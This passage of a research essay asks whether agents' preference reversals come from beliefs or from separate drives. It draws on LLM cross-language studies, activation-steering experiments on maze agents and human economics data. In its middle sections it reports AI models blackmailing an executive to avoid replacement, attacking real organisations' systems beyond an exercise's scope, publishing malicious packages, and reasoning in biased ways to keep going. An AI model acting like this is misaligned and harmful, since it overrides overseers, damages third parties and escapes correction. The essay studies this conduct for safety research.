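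Models trained mostly on English could similarly judge differently in Chinese because it is a foreign language to them. This explanation is less plausible for models from Chinese developers, unless they too learned mainly from English text. Four of the five such models that Li and colleagues tested also judged the Reddit stories more leniently in Chinese.

### Stating the asker's country or the norms

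*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) uses the control from the opening example. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Some prompts added a sentence like "I am from India", in English or the country's language. Two other models then scored the advice from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first).

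When the prompt stated the country, using the local language instead of English lowered Claude's score by 0.14 points and raised Gemini's by 0.14. GPT-5.4's score did not change significantly, as the single-goal reading predicts. Claude's shift could also fit that reading, because an Indian who writes in Hindi may hold more traditional views than one who writes in English. Gemini's shift in the opposite direction is harder to explain this way. Neither shift is strong evidence, since the p-values were 0.017 and 0.034 in a test of three models.

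Other studies combine prompt languages with assigned nationalities. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) pairs English and Chinese prompts with an American, a Chinese or no assigned culture. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) uses 20 languages and reports that the models' answers for different countries all lie close to the middle of nearly every scale. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) reports that the effect of language on several kinds of moral value differs between models.

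When a prompt only names a country, the model must infer what people there consider right. Experimenters can remove this uncertainty by stating the norms. In *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024) gave three models dilemmas and explicit ethical policies in six languages. GPT-4 was the most consistent, while ChatGPT and Llama2-70B-Chat showed substantial bias outside English. Either those two models had values that overrode the policies, or they understood the policies less well in other languages.

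Li and colleagues ran a small version of this control on 30 stories. They told three models to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. The share of verdicts that differed from the English ones fell from 50% to 37% for Ernie, from 29% to 25% for Qwen and from 12% to 8% for Claude. For Qwen and Claude, the drop was about one story each. The remaining differences could reflect values that the instruction did not control, or they could be changes that any rewording would produce.

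### What models believe about the asker

The single-goal reading requires a model to form a belief about the asker and then use it. Miao and colleagues tested these steps separately with conversations that contained cultural clues, such as a French shop or phone number. The models then had to read a temperature, distance or price from a picture and state it in units that suited the user. They named the user's country correctly about 80% of the time with one clue and almost always with two. But they often failed to use that country's units unless the prompt told them to work out the user's background first.

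When there were no clues about the asker, several models that were willing to guess the asker's country most often chose the United States, yet the models mostly used metric units. Asking a model who it thinks the asker is can therefore show what it can infer, but not whether the inference affected its answer. Units are also much simpler than moral norms, since each country has an official system of measurement.

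In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had four recent models estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies would find 150 everyday scenarios, such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various places. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as people's actual ratings. For a typical scenario, the correlation between the estimates and the ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33.

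These errors matter for interpreting Farid and colleagues' results, because a model with such vague beliefs could try to follow Hindi speakers' norms and still give answers that most Hindi speakers reject. The errors might also help explain why Jeripity Venkata found that all three models' advice was too individualist for Nigeria and too collectivist for Japan, compared with surveys. A model that barely distinguishes between countries would make both mistakes.

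In Eriksson and colleagues' experiment, prompting in the local language improved the models' estimates only modestly. The researchers also compared Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same survey in Arabic. None of the models reproduced the measured differences between the two countries, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. The prompt's language could not distinguish the two countries, but the prompt also named the country, so the models seem to have lacked information about the differences or failed to use it.

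### Changes of format

Effects of language and nationality mean little if trivial changes to a question have effects just as large. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models survey questions and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a 0-to-1 scale, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. The language effects in Claude and Gemini are equivalent to about 0.04 on such a scale, and Jeripity Venkata used only one wording of each dilemma.

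Khan and colleagues also reexamined a finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. GPT-4o favoured some countries when it had to choose between them, but once the researchers added a neutral option, it chose that option every time.

Assigning a nationality did not make the models answer like people from that country. Even when Khan and colleagues optimized the prompts using human answers, the models' answers differed from those of people in the 15 surveyed countries almost twice as much as the countries' answers differed from one another. A gap this large makes it hard to argue that naming a nationality activates a coherent set of national values.

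Some of the changes Khan and colleagues tested were not trivial, though. In another experiment, the models rated job application letters as a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach, and an agent with one goal might have reason to answer differently in each role. They also say that their results do not make cultural evaluations fundamentally invalid. Some findings hold when the format changes. When Eriksson and colleagues changed the question and the response scale, all four models still underestimated the differences between societies.

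### Combining the controls

Translation errors probably do not explain Li and colleagues' main result. Bilingual reviewers checked a sample of the stories, and repeating the Reddit experiment with Google Translate gave average effects of 7.79 points for reasoning language and 3.35 for story language. But a model can misunderstand an accurate translation, and Li and colleagues did not test comprehension separately.

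A more decisive experiment on the paternity-test dilemma would state in every prompt where the family lives and what people there think of such demands. The experimenter would use several paraphrases in each language and ask the model who had refused what, where the asker lives and which norms apply. If the model answered these questions correctly in both languages but still condemned the parents much more often in English, different beliefs about the asker would be unlikely to explain the difference.

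The remaining difference could be a learned response to familiar phrases, so the experimenter should repeat the test with an invented family custom that creates the same conflict between loyalty and equal treatment.

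## Reading and editing the internal states of trained agents

When a language model is asked what it believes about a situation, its answer may not match whatever produced its choice. Instead of relying on the answer, researchers can record the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. They can also change some of these numbers and let the network finish computing its output.

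A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations. A common kind estimates the probability that some statement is true as

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations at one point in the network. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b by fitting them to examples for which they know the answer.

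The agent described earlier picks A 80% of the time after cue 1 and 20% after cue 2. If an accurate probe shows that the agent gives A a 0.85 chance of yielding a reward after cue 1 and a 0.15 chance after cue 2, its belief changed along with its choice. If the probe reads 0.5 after both cues, a change in that belief did not cause the reversal, though some other belief may have changed.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. For example, a network that navigates mazes from images may encode the colour of the walls across many layers even if the colour doesn't affect where it goes. Researchers therefore need to edit activations as well as read them. In the two-cue example, they could copy the activations that represent the belief from a run with cue 2 into a run with cue 1, and then do the same with the activations that represent the drives.

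| Edit to a run with cue 1 | A chosen, if the cue changes beliefs | A chosen, if the cue changes drives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Copy in the belief from a run with cue 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Copy in the drives from a run with cue 2 | 80% | 20% |

This is a yoked design within a single agent. *Activation steering* changes behaviour by editing activations, without retraining the network. The hard part is knowing which activations represent a belief and which a drive.

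### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

The best-studied case is a network that Lauro Langosco and co-authors trained to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) analyses how the network chooses its moves. At each step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze and moves the mouse one square or leaves it where it is. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When researchers later put the cheese in other places, the mouse sometimes went to it, sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead, and in a few mazes did neither.

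Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the route to the cheese leaves the route to the corner. Using three distances, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to reach cheese that was close to the corner, a few steps from the fork, or close to the fork in a straight line.

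They took this as evidence that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. But each step takes time, so a mouse with one goal might also fetch nearby cheese and skip distant cheese. Straight-line distance is better evidence, because it doesn't affect how long the trip takes for a given number of steps. Its effect was small, though, and leaving it out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%. Across 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, greater straight-line distance made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese in nine, made no difference in three and made it slightly more likely in one.

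The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most. In an earlier blog post with the same title as the paper, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) show a maze in which the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner. In another maze, it won't make a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. A dislike of long trips can't explain both choices. A single goal could still explain them if a network trained only on cheese near the corner is bad at detecting cheese anywhere else.

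### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that works as a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in which the positive values moved when the researchers moved the cheese.

If these channels carry only the location of the cheese, their values should be interchangeable between any two mazes with cheese in the same place. Mini and colleagues tested this in 200 mazes by replacing the eleven channels' values with those from another maze. The replacement changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the cheese's location, but they carry some other information.

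The contrast was weaker when averaged across all the squares of a maze. Values from a maze with randomly placed cheese changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by an average of 1.26%, compared with 0.88% for values from a maze with cheese in the same place. For eleven other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%.

In one experiment, Mini and colleagues changed one of the 32,768 activations by setting a single point on the grid of channel 55 to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

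### Is channel 55 a belief or a motive?

Turner and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of the blog post asked why it wasn't simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the sign for a railway station can change where travellers think the station is without changing how much they want to catch a train.

One of the researchers' two replies was that any motivation must be made of simpler parts that don't look like motivation on their own. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant the whole circuit that draws the mouse to the cheese, including the part that registers its location. This usage is reasonable, but it counts some beliefs as part of a motive, so we can no longer tell the two readings apart by editing the "motivation".

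The other reply was that different channels seem to start separate computations, each making the mouse more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. This would support multiple drives if those conditions were unrelated to how easy the cheese was to reach.

The disagreement is easier to see in a formula for the value of a route:

V(route) = a(c) · [leads to where the cheese seems to be] + b(c) · [leads to the corner]

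Each bracket equals 1 if its description is true of the route and 0 otherwise. The numbers a and b are the strengths of the two drives in context c. Editing channel 55 changes which route makes the first bracket equal 1, but a mouse with only one drive would also respond to this edit. To demonstrate a drive, researchers would have to change a or b without changing the brackets.

An edit called the cheese vector seemed at first to do this. The researchers put the mouse at its starting square and recorded the activations with the cheese present and with it absent:

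cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every square the mouse visited. Across 100 mazes, the mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. Adding random numbers of a similar size made its movements incoherent instead, so subtracting the vector was not just damaging the network.

Subtracting the vector might have lowered a, leaving a mouse that detected the cheese but had no interest in it. Or it might have erased the cheese from the network's map. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested the second possibility. It would explain why adding the vector had no effect, since the network had already registered the cheese. It also predicts that a vector from one maze will work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place, and the team found that the cheese had to be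 within about two squares of its original position.

In the most direct check, Mini and colleagues compared the edited network with an unedited one running in the same maze without the cheese. The two often behaved identically, although they differed in a few mazes. The researchers concluded that subtracting the vector probably removes the network's ability to see cheese at that location. The edit therefore mostly changed the network's belief about whether cheese was there, even though it looked like a change of goal.

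In the channel 55 experiment, however, writing in a strong signal by hand often failed to make distant places as attractive as near ones. This counts against the version of the single-goal reading in which the mouse ignored distant cheese only because the network barely detected it. Later layers must give the same signal less weight in some places than in others. That could be a drive whose strength depends on context, or the later layers could be poor at planning routes to places where cheese never appeared in training.

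A channel in a later layer of the same network is similarly hard to interpret. In mazes like those used in training, this channel is highly active when the path to the cheese leads up, and the mouse goes up. When the cheese is elsewhere, the channel is often highly active if the path to the corner leads up, and the mouse still goes up. In 1,000 mazes with cheese at the bottom right, switching the channel off raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The channel may carry a drive towards the corner, or a mistaken belief that the cheese is up. A probe could help by showing whether another part of the network still represents the correct direction of the cheese when this channel points to the corner.

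Turner also found an edit that makes the mouse more likely to go to the top-right corner. He opened a corridor to the extreme top-right square in a copy of a maze, recorded how the activations changed, and added that change to the network's activations in the original maze. Subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects, as one would expect if the network had two drives that researchers could adjust separately.

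But this vector came from a maze with an open corridor, so adding it may have made the network treat the way to the corner as open. Mini and colleagues suggest that adding it raises the priority the network gives to the corner. Neither idea explains why subtracting the vector left the mouse just as likely to go to the corner. At twenty times the normal strength, the edit made the mouse much more likely to move down or left, away from the corner, so results from very strong edits may reveal little about how the unedited network chooses.

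### Keys that open nothing

Researchers have since trained a smaller network on a game with more than one target. The agent had to collect a blue key, a green key and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it could reach a gem. In one test, they removed the locks and put the three keys and the gem in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze. The agent could now go straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first 93% of the time.

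This resembles an outcome devaluation experiment, because removing the locks made the keys worthless. An agent that wanted only the gem and understood that there was nothing to unlock would have skipped the keys. But Adams and Dickinson's rats had learned from experience that the pellets made them ill, while nothing in the game had taught the network that a key is useless without a lock. The agent might have a drive to collect keys, a habit of visiting objects in a fixed order, or a mistaken belief that it still needed the keys.

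The researchers changed the agent's target by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. Adding 4.8 made it go for the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time. The agent could still find its way around the maze. A natural interpretation is that the edit weakened one drive and strengthened another.

Recordings from whole games suggest a different explanation. Activations are strongly negative around places the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object. Adding a positive number therefore makes the activations look as they do later in the game, when the blue key is gone. The agent may pursue the green key because the edit has given it a false belief about its progress. This explanation doesn't account for the red key, since subtracting a number should make the activations look as they do near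 the start of the game.

In another experiment, the researchers set the activations for some parts of the maze to zero. The agent then avoided those parts in every test, although nothing blocked its way. It did so whichever object was there, so the edit seems to have changed which places the agent treated as worth visiting rather than how strongly it sought a particular key. The researchers could also redirect the agent by raising a single point in one channel, but this usually required values far above the normal range. That is weaker evidence about how the agent ordinarily picks a target than the first edit, because zero is a value these activations normally take.

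### The belief that a situation is a test

For language models, one of the most important beliefs to separate from motives is the belief that a situation is a test. The UK's AI Security Institute defines *evaluation awareness* as a model recognising that it is being evaluated and changing its behaviour as a result. This definition combines a belief with its effect on choice, but a model could have the belief without the effect. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the model's main behavioural assessment. That figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being tested, or whether it acted differently.

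Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, give models the role of a research assistant in a simulated AI company and measure whether the models sabotage safety research. They separately measure how well the models can distinguish evaluation from real use.

In a 2025 study of what they called agentic misalignment, Aengus Lynch and co-authors had Claude Opus 4 work for a fictional company that planned to replace it. The model could try to prevent this by blackmailing an executive. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

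A single goal could explain the difference if the model wanted to avoid replacement in every run but expected testers to disapprove of blackmail. But the researchers did not randomly assign whether the model believed the situation was real, so whatever inclined it towards blackmail in a particular run may also have led it to that belief. Researchers would need to change the belief themselves to find out whether it caused the choice.

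### Mistaken or reckless?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced this problem outside the laboratory. In September 2026 it published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

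Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. In its new assessment, Anthropic tried to distinguish mistaken belief from recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep pursuing the task even if this could cause harm.

The difference can be written as

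V(proceed) = T − p · H

where T is how much the model values completing the task, p is the probability it gives to the target being real, and H is how bad it considers harm to a real target. A mistaken model has too low a p. A reckless one has too low an H compared with T. Both have a single goal, although a reckless model's goal is a worse one.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. To test whether this belief affected its actions, Anthropic added signs that the environment was real and restarted the model from just before it committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model stated that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It took actions outside the exercise in about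 45% of replays, with or without the added signs.

This evidence alone suggests that the belief had little effect on the choice. But when Anthropic added a line plainly saying that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

One goal can account for both results. Suppose T is 6 and H is 10, so that the model proceeds whenever p is below 0.6. If signs that the situation is real raise p from 0.1 to 0.4, the model will mention the risk but still proceed, while a plain statement that raises p to nearly 1 will stop it. This is a simplification, because the model's choices varied from one replay to the next. But the example shows that even when a belief matters to a choice, a change in the belief can be too small to change the choice.

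A different experiment is harder to explain with a fixed goal and changing beliefs. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next step, it stopped in 90% of replays. When one, two or three of the model's own turns separated the reminder from that step, it stopped in 55%, 45% and 40% of replays, respectively.

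The reminder was still in the text three turns later, and it was still true. If the model had updated its belief about what was allowed, the effect should have lasted. The pattern fits a drive to continue that grows stronger as the model works, and a competing drive to obey that the reminder briefly activates. It also fits a single goal if the model pays most attention to whatever it read last. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

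### When a motive changes a belief

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to the plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. Fewer than 200 actions later, this had fallen to about 15%, and for a long stretch it was close to zero, even though the model kept seeing evidence that the internet was real.

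The model could recognise this evidence. When Anthropic showed each piece to a separate copy of Mythos 5 without the rest of the transcript, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said so for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, because the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

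This is a problem for the test at the start of this section, which treats beliefs and drives as separate causes. If a drive to finish the task lowers the model's estimate of how likely a target is to be real, a probe will show the belief changing along with the choice. Copying the belief into another run may also reproduce the choice. A researcher could then attribute the choice to the belief alone, although the drive had produced that belief.

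To detect this, researchers have to change the motive and see whether the belief changes. Anthropic did something similar with an unreleased research model that had attacked outside systems after its assigned target shut down. It replayed the run with instructions that allowed the model to end a broken task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns every time it was restarted from the point where it found its target gone. When restarted from a later point, where it was considering whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. The permission to stop was not evidence about the internet, so changing the pressure to continue was enough to change the model's choice. Researchers could next check whether a model with permission to stop also judges the evidence more accurately.

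Anthropic tested the research model's beliefs by writing a sentence into its reasoning shortly before it chose whether to continue. The model backed off in every replay when the sentence asserted that the situation was real, and in none when it asserted that the internet was simulated. It backed off 14% of the time with a neutral sentence and 5.5% with nothing added. This model's choice seems to depend on its belief much more than Mythos 5's did. But the inserted sentence was an outright assertion, which usually stopped Mythos 5 too, so the two models may be less different than they appear.

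### Testing the wrong belief

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name closely resembled that of its fictional target. When asked, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. Anthropic edited the transcript to test both beliefs.

| Information added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 accessed the real system |
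|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the user prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a large difference, while evidence that the company was real made almost none because the model already believed it. Researchers who had measured only the belief that the company was real would have found it unchanged and might have wrongly concluded that beliefs did not explain the attack.

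The last row is weaker evidence for a belief than the third. A user's prohibition gives the model information about what is allowed, but it is also an instruction and might activate a drive to obey. The notice came from the attacked system, which had no authority over the model, so it more likely worked by changing what the model believed. The model's belief that it had permission can't have been very firm, because whenever Anthropic asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded that it had none.

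A belief can also have opposite effects in different tasks. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all of these harmful runs, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. In the blackmail study, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 caused less harm when it said it was in a test.

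A model that always wanted to do what its testers wanted could hack in one test and refrain from blackmail in another, since people who set a hacking exercise want hacking and people who set up a chance for blackmail presumably don't want blackmail. So before researchers edit a model's belief that it is being tested, they need to know what it thinks the test is for. The harmful runs in Anthropic's simulation are also hard to interpret because the models were right that it was fake.

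Mythos 5 also behaved badly without the configuration error. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a security test in which UK AISI had deliberately turned on internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

### What the activations added

The experiments on these incidents mostly edited the text that a model read, or the reasoning it appeared to have written, so they could not show whether Mythos 5's statements matched its internal state. Anthropic tried to find out with two tools. One, a natural language autoencoder, produces a written description of a set of activations. The other, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word.

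The template lens found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The model called the environment simulated during 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, though the model's reasoning at that point expressed no doubt that it was simulated. If the descriptions are accurate, Mythos 5 had more reason to stop than it acknowledged in its reasoning, and recklessness explains more of its behaviour than mistaken belief does.

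Anthropic considers this evidence weak. The autoencoder can invent things, and it may sometimes just describe what the model is writing. For example, it described some of the model's answers as justifications for continuing. Those answers did argue that the environment was simulated, so the description would fit even if the model sincerely believed them. A sign of the idea "this is real" doesn't necessarily show that the model believed it either, because a network may need to represent a real payment page to describe a page as an imitation of one.

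Anthropic gives more weight to a finding when both tools point to the same concept, but it does not treat either result as decisive. The tools are easier to trust as a source of hypotheses that researchers can test by editing the agent's internal states.

For Mythos 5, researchers could strengthen the activations that seem to represent "this is real" and leave the transcript unchanged. If the model then stopped, its belief that the internet was real had been too weak to restrain it, and correcting that belief would be enough. If it carried on even though its answers to other questions showed that it now believed the internet was real, they could try weakening whatever seems to represent the urge to finish the task. After this second edit, they would need to check that the model could still do ordinary security work, since a model that had lost the ability to attack anything would also stop.

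## Whether different reversals rise and fall together

A drive should produce a pattern across many choices, which researchers can look for in people even though they can't edit a brain as precisely as they edit a network. If one drive causes several reversals, people in whom it is easily aroused should be prone to all of them. For instance, a fear of loss might make someone gamble to avoid a sure loss and also demand far more for a lottery ticket they own than they would pay for it. A cue that arouses this fear should then make both reversals larger.

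### The one-factor model

A *latent factor* is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from the way several measured behaviours rise and fall together. In the simplest model, the size of a person's reversal on task i is

Rᵢ = λᵢ · D + eᵢ

where D is how strongly the context activates the drive in that person, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the task. The loading λᵢ is how much the drive matters to that reversal. Each Rᵢ and D has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the eᵢ are unrelated to D and to one another, D is the only thing two reversals share, and their correlation is the product of their loadings:

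rᵢⱼ = λᵢ · λⱼ

Loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 give these correlations:

| | Reversal 2 | Reversal 3 | Reversal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Reversal 2 | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Reversal 3 | | | 0.30 |

The single-factor model can be tested because it requires r₁₂ · r₃₄ to equal r₁₃ · r₂₄, since each product contains all four loadings once. Here, 0.56 × 0.30 and 0.48 × 0.35 both equal 0.168. If reversals 1 and 2 also shared another cause, r₁₂ might be 0.70, which would raise the first product to 0.21 and leave the second unchanged. The test needs at least four reversals because a single factor can fit almost any three positive correlations.

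Random measurement error shrinks the correlations but doesn't invalidate the check. If half of the variation in each measured reversal is noise, every correlation halves and both products fall to 0.042, so they are still equal.

Passing the check would show that the reversals have one thing in common, but D could as easily be a belief or an ability as a drive. A drive of constant strength would not produce reversals, so the relevant evidence is about how much people change between contexts. Only some of the human evidence is about this, and most of it is about how cautious, patient or generous people are.

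### Correlations among students

Dean and Ortoleva (2019), in *The empirical relationship between nonstandard economic behaviors*, measured 11 behaviours in 190 students. Four involve a change between contexts. Present bias is the extra impatience people show when a reward is immediate. The endowment effect is the gap between the price at which people will sell something and the price they will pay for it. In the common ratio effect, someone prefers a sure $4 to an 80% chance of a larger prize, but chooses the chance at the larger prize when both probabilities are divided by four. The common consequence effect is a similar reversal between lotteries.

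An earlier version of the paper, Dean and Ortoleva's *Is it All Connected?* (2015), gives the individual correlations. The common ratio and common consequence effects had a correlation of 0.30. But neither was significantly related to present bias, or to the endowment effect after controlling for other attitudes to risk. A single drive is therefore unlikely to produce all four effects, unless the measures were too noisy to reveal it.

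The students' attitudes to risk also fail the one-factor check. Students valued bets on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag with an unknown mix of colours, and from a bag whose mix a computer had chosen at random. Aversion to the first bet correlated at 0.83 with aversion to the second. Reluctance to buy a lottery correlated at 0.63 with reluctance to risk a loss on a coin toss. The product of these two correlations is 0.52, while pairing the same four measures in the other two ways gives products of about 0.05. A single factor would make all three products roughly equal, so at least two factors must be involved.

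Dean and Ortoleva summarised seven attitudes to risk with three components, which accounted for 74% of the variation. The first covered risk aversion and both kinds of uncertain bag, the second covered losses and buying, and the third covered the common ratio and common consequence effects. The second looks most like a motive, because a fear of loss would make people reluctant both to risk losing money on a coin toss and to part with money for a lottery.

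A larger test did not support that interpretation. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) used surveys of 4,000 US adults and found little evidence that the endowment effect was related to loss aversion for lotteries. Buying and selling prices were at best weakly correlated. Dean and Ortoleva were both on the team, so the disagreement can't come from rival research groups. The 2023 result deserves more weight because its sample was larger and more varied.

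### Correlations in the wider population

Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Econographics*, measured 21 behaviours in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and reduced them to six components. The generosity component looks like a motive. It combines altruism, trust and two measures of returning favours, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.86.

Another component is a willingness to punish. Participants learned that one player had sent all their money to another and received nothing back. They could then pay to punish either player. About two-thirds punished the selfish player and one-third punished the generous one. Almost everyone who punished the generous player also punished the selfish one. A sense of justice explains only part of this pattern, and a drive to hurt others would explain more of it. But people with lower cognitive ability punished more, so some of them may have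 misunderstood the game.

The other components look less like motives. One is overconfidence, which is a set of beliefs. Another combines aversion to unknown odds with aversion to complicated lotteries, and could reflect dislike of such gambles or confusion about them.

Caution about ordinary lotteries split into two nearly unrelated components, depending largely on how the question was laid out. Chapman and colleagues mostly used lists in which one option stays the same while the other improves line by line. The line at which a person switches shows how much they value the fixed option. People who seemed cautious when the lottery was fixed did not usually seem cautious when the sum of money was fixed, though a drive for safety should have affected both kinds of choice. People may instead use the fixed option as a reference point, although Chapman and colleagues found that common theories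 of reference points did not fit the whole pattern. One of the two components also included a dislike of unequal payments, and no theory they considered predicts that this dislike would appear only in that component.

Chapman and colleagues left the endowment and common ratio effects out of this analysis because each is the difference between two measures they had already included. The six components therefore describe people's preferences more than their preference reversals.

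Stango and Zinman (2020), in *We are all Behavioral, More or Less*, came closer to testing whether people have a general tendency to reverse their preferences. They gave 845 Americans the same tests twice, three years apart, and looked for 17 biases, including present bias and inconsistent choices. The median person had 10 of them. After correcting for measurement error, the average correlation between two biases was 0.13, and between biases of the same type it was 0.25.

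If one factor caused all 17 biases equally, a correlation of 0.13 would imply loadings of about 0.36, and the factor would explain only 13% of the variation in each bias. The stronger correlations within types suggest several factors. Stango and Zinman found eight when they analysed the biases together with cognitive skills, personality and standard measures of risk aversion and patience. The published version, *We Are All Behavioural, More, or Less* (2023), reports four in a narrower set of 20 measures. The number of factors depends partly on which measures researchers include, so it can't serve as a count of drives.

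The four factors cover beliefs, the quality of decisions, impatience, and attitudes to risk. Stango and Zinman conclude that limits on thinking or attention produce many biases at once, which is closer to the single-goal reading. But in the 2020 version, people with better cognitive skills were more averse to losses and to unknown odds, so greater ability doesn't reduce every bias.

The economist Tomáš Jagelka separated what people want from how accurately they choose it. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Are Economists' Preferences Psychologists' Personality Traits?* (2024), personality was related to which outcomes people preferred, and cognitive skill was related to their mistakes. If reversals are mostly mistakes, different reversals could rise and fall together because some people calculate better than others.

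### A general taste for risk

*Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) provides the best evidence of a general factor. The researchers gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin. Some were questions about attitudes or about activities such as smoking and gambling, and the rest were tasks in which people mostly played for money.

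A general factor and seven narrower ones explained 31% of the variation in the measures, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that. Scores on the general factor were also stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between the first and second tests among 109 people who repeated them after six months.

However, this factor explained almost nothing about behaviour in the choice tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was only 0.08. Noise was part of the reason, since the average correlation between the first and second attempts at a task was 0.46. Correcting for this noise by dividing 0.08 by 0.46 gives roughly 0.17, which is still small. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, covering 358 measures, likewise found that choice tasks gave much less stable results than questionnaires.

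The questionnaires may correlate with one another because some people like to describe themselves as daring. Frey and colleagues reply that, in research on impulsivity, self-descriptions match acquaintances' descriptions much better than choice tasks do. Even if the factor is a real taste for risk, it is a trait that people carry from one situation to another. A context-triggered drive should change people's preferences when the context changes, and Frey and colleagues suggest that each task's format and wording may lead people to construct a different preference. That would explain the low correlations whether each task changes people's beliefs and attention or activates a different drive.

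### Mating and threat cues

An experimenter can try to activate a drive with a cue, assigning people at random to receive it or not, so that differences in ability or personality should even out between the groups. In the one-factor example, a cue that raises D by half a standard deviation should shift the four reversals by 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 standard deviations. This assumes that the cue changes the same thing that makes people differ.

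The psychologists Vladas Griskevicius and Douglas Kenrick, with co-authors, argued that mating and threat cues shift several preferences together. In a dissertation supervised by Kenrick, *The Functionality of Risk-Taking*, Li (2012) explains why a man looking for a partner might take financial risks. Taking them could advertise his genetic fitness, help him compete with other men for status, or earn him resources to offer a partner.

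Griskevicius, Kenrick and co-authors reported in 2007 that romantic cues made men want to spend more on conspicuous goods. In 2012, Li, Kenrick and co-authors reported that thoughts of romance reduced men's aversion to losses, while thoughts of physical danger increased it in both sexes. This theory predicts which choices should change, in which direction and for whom, whereas researchers name a factor only after they find it.

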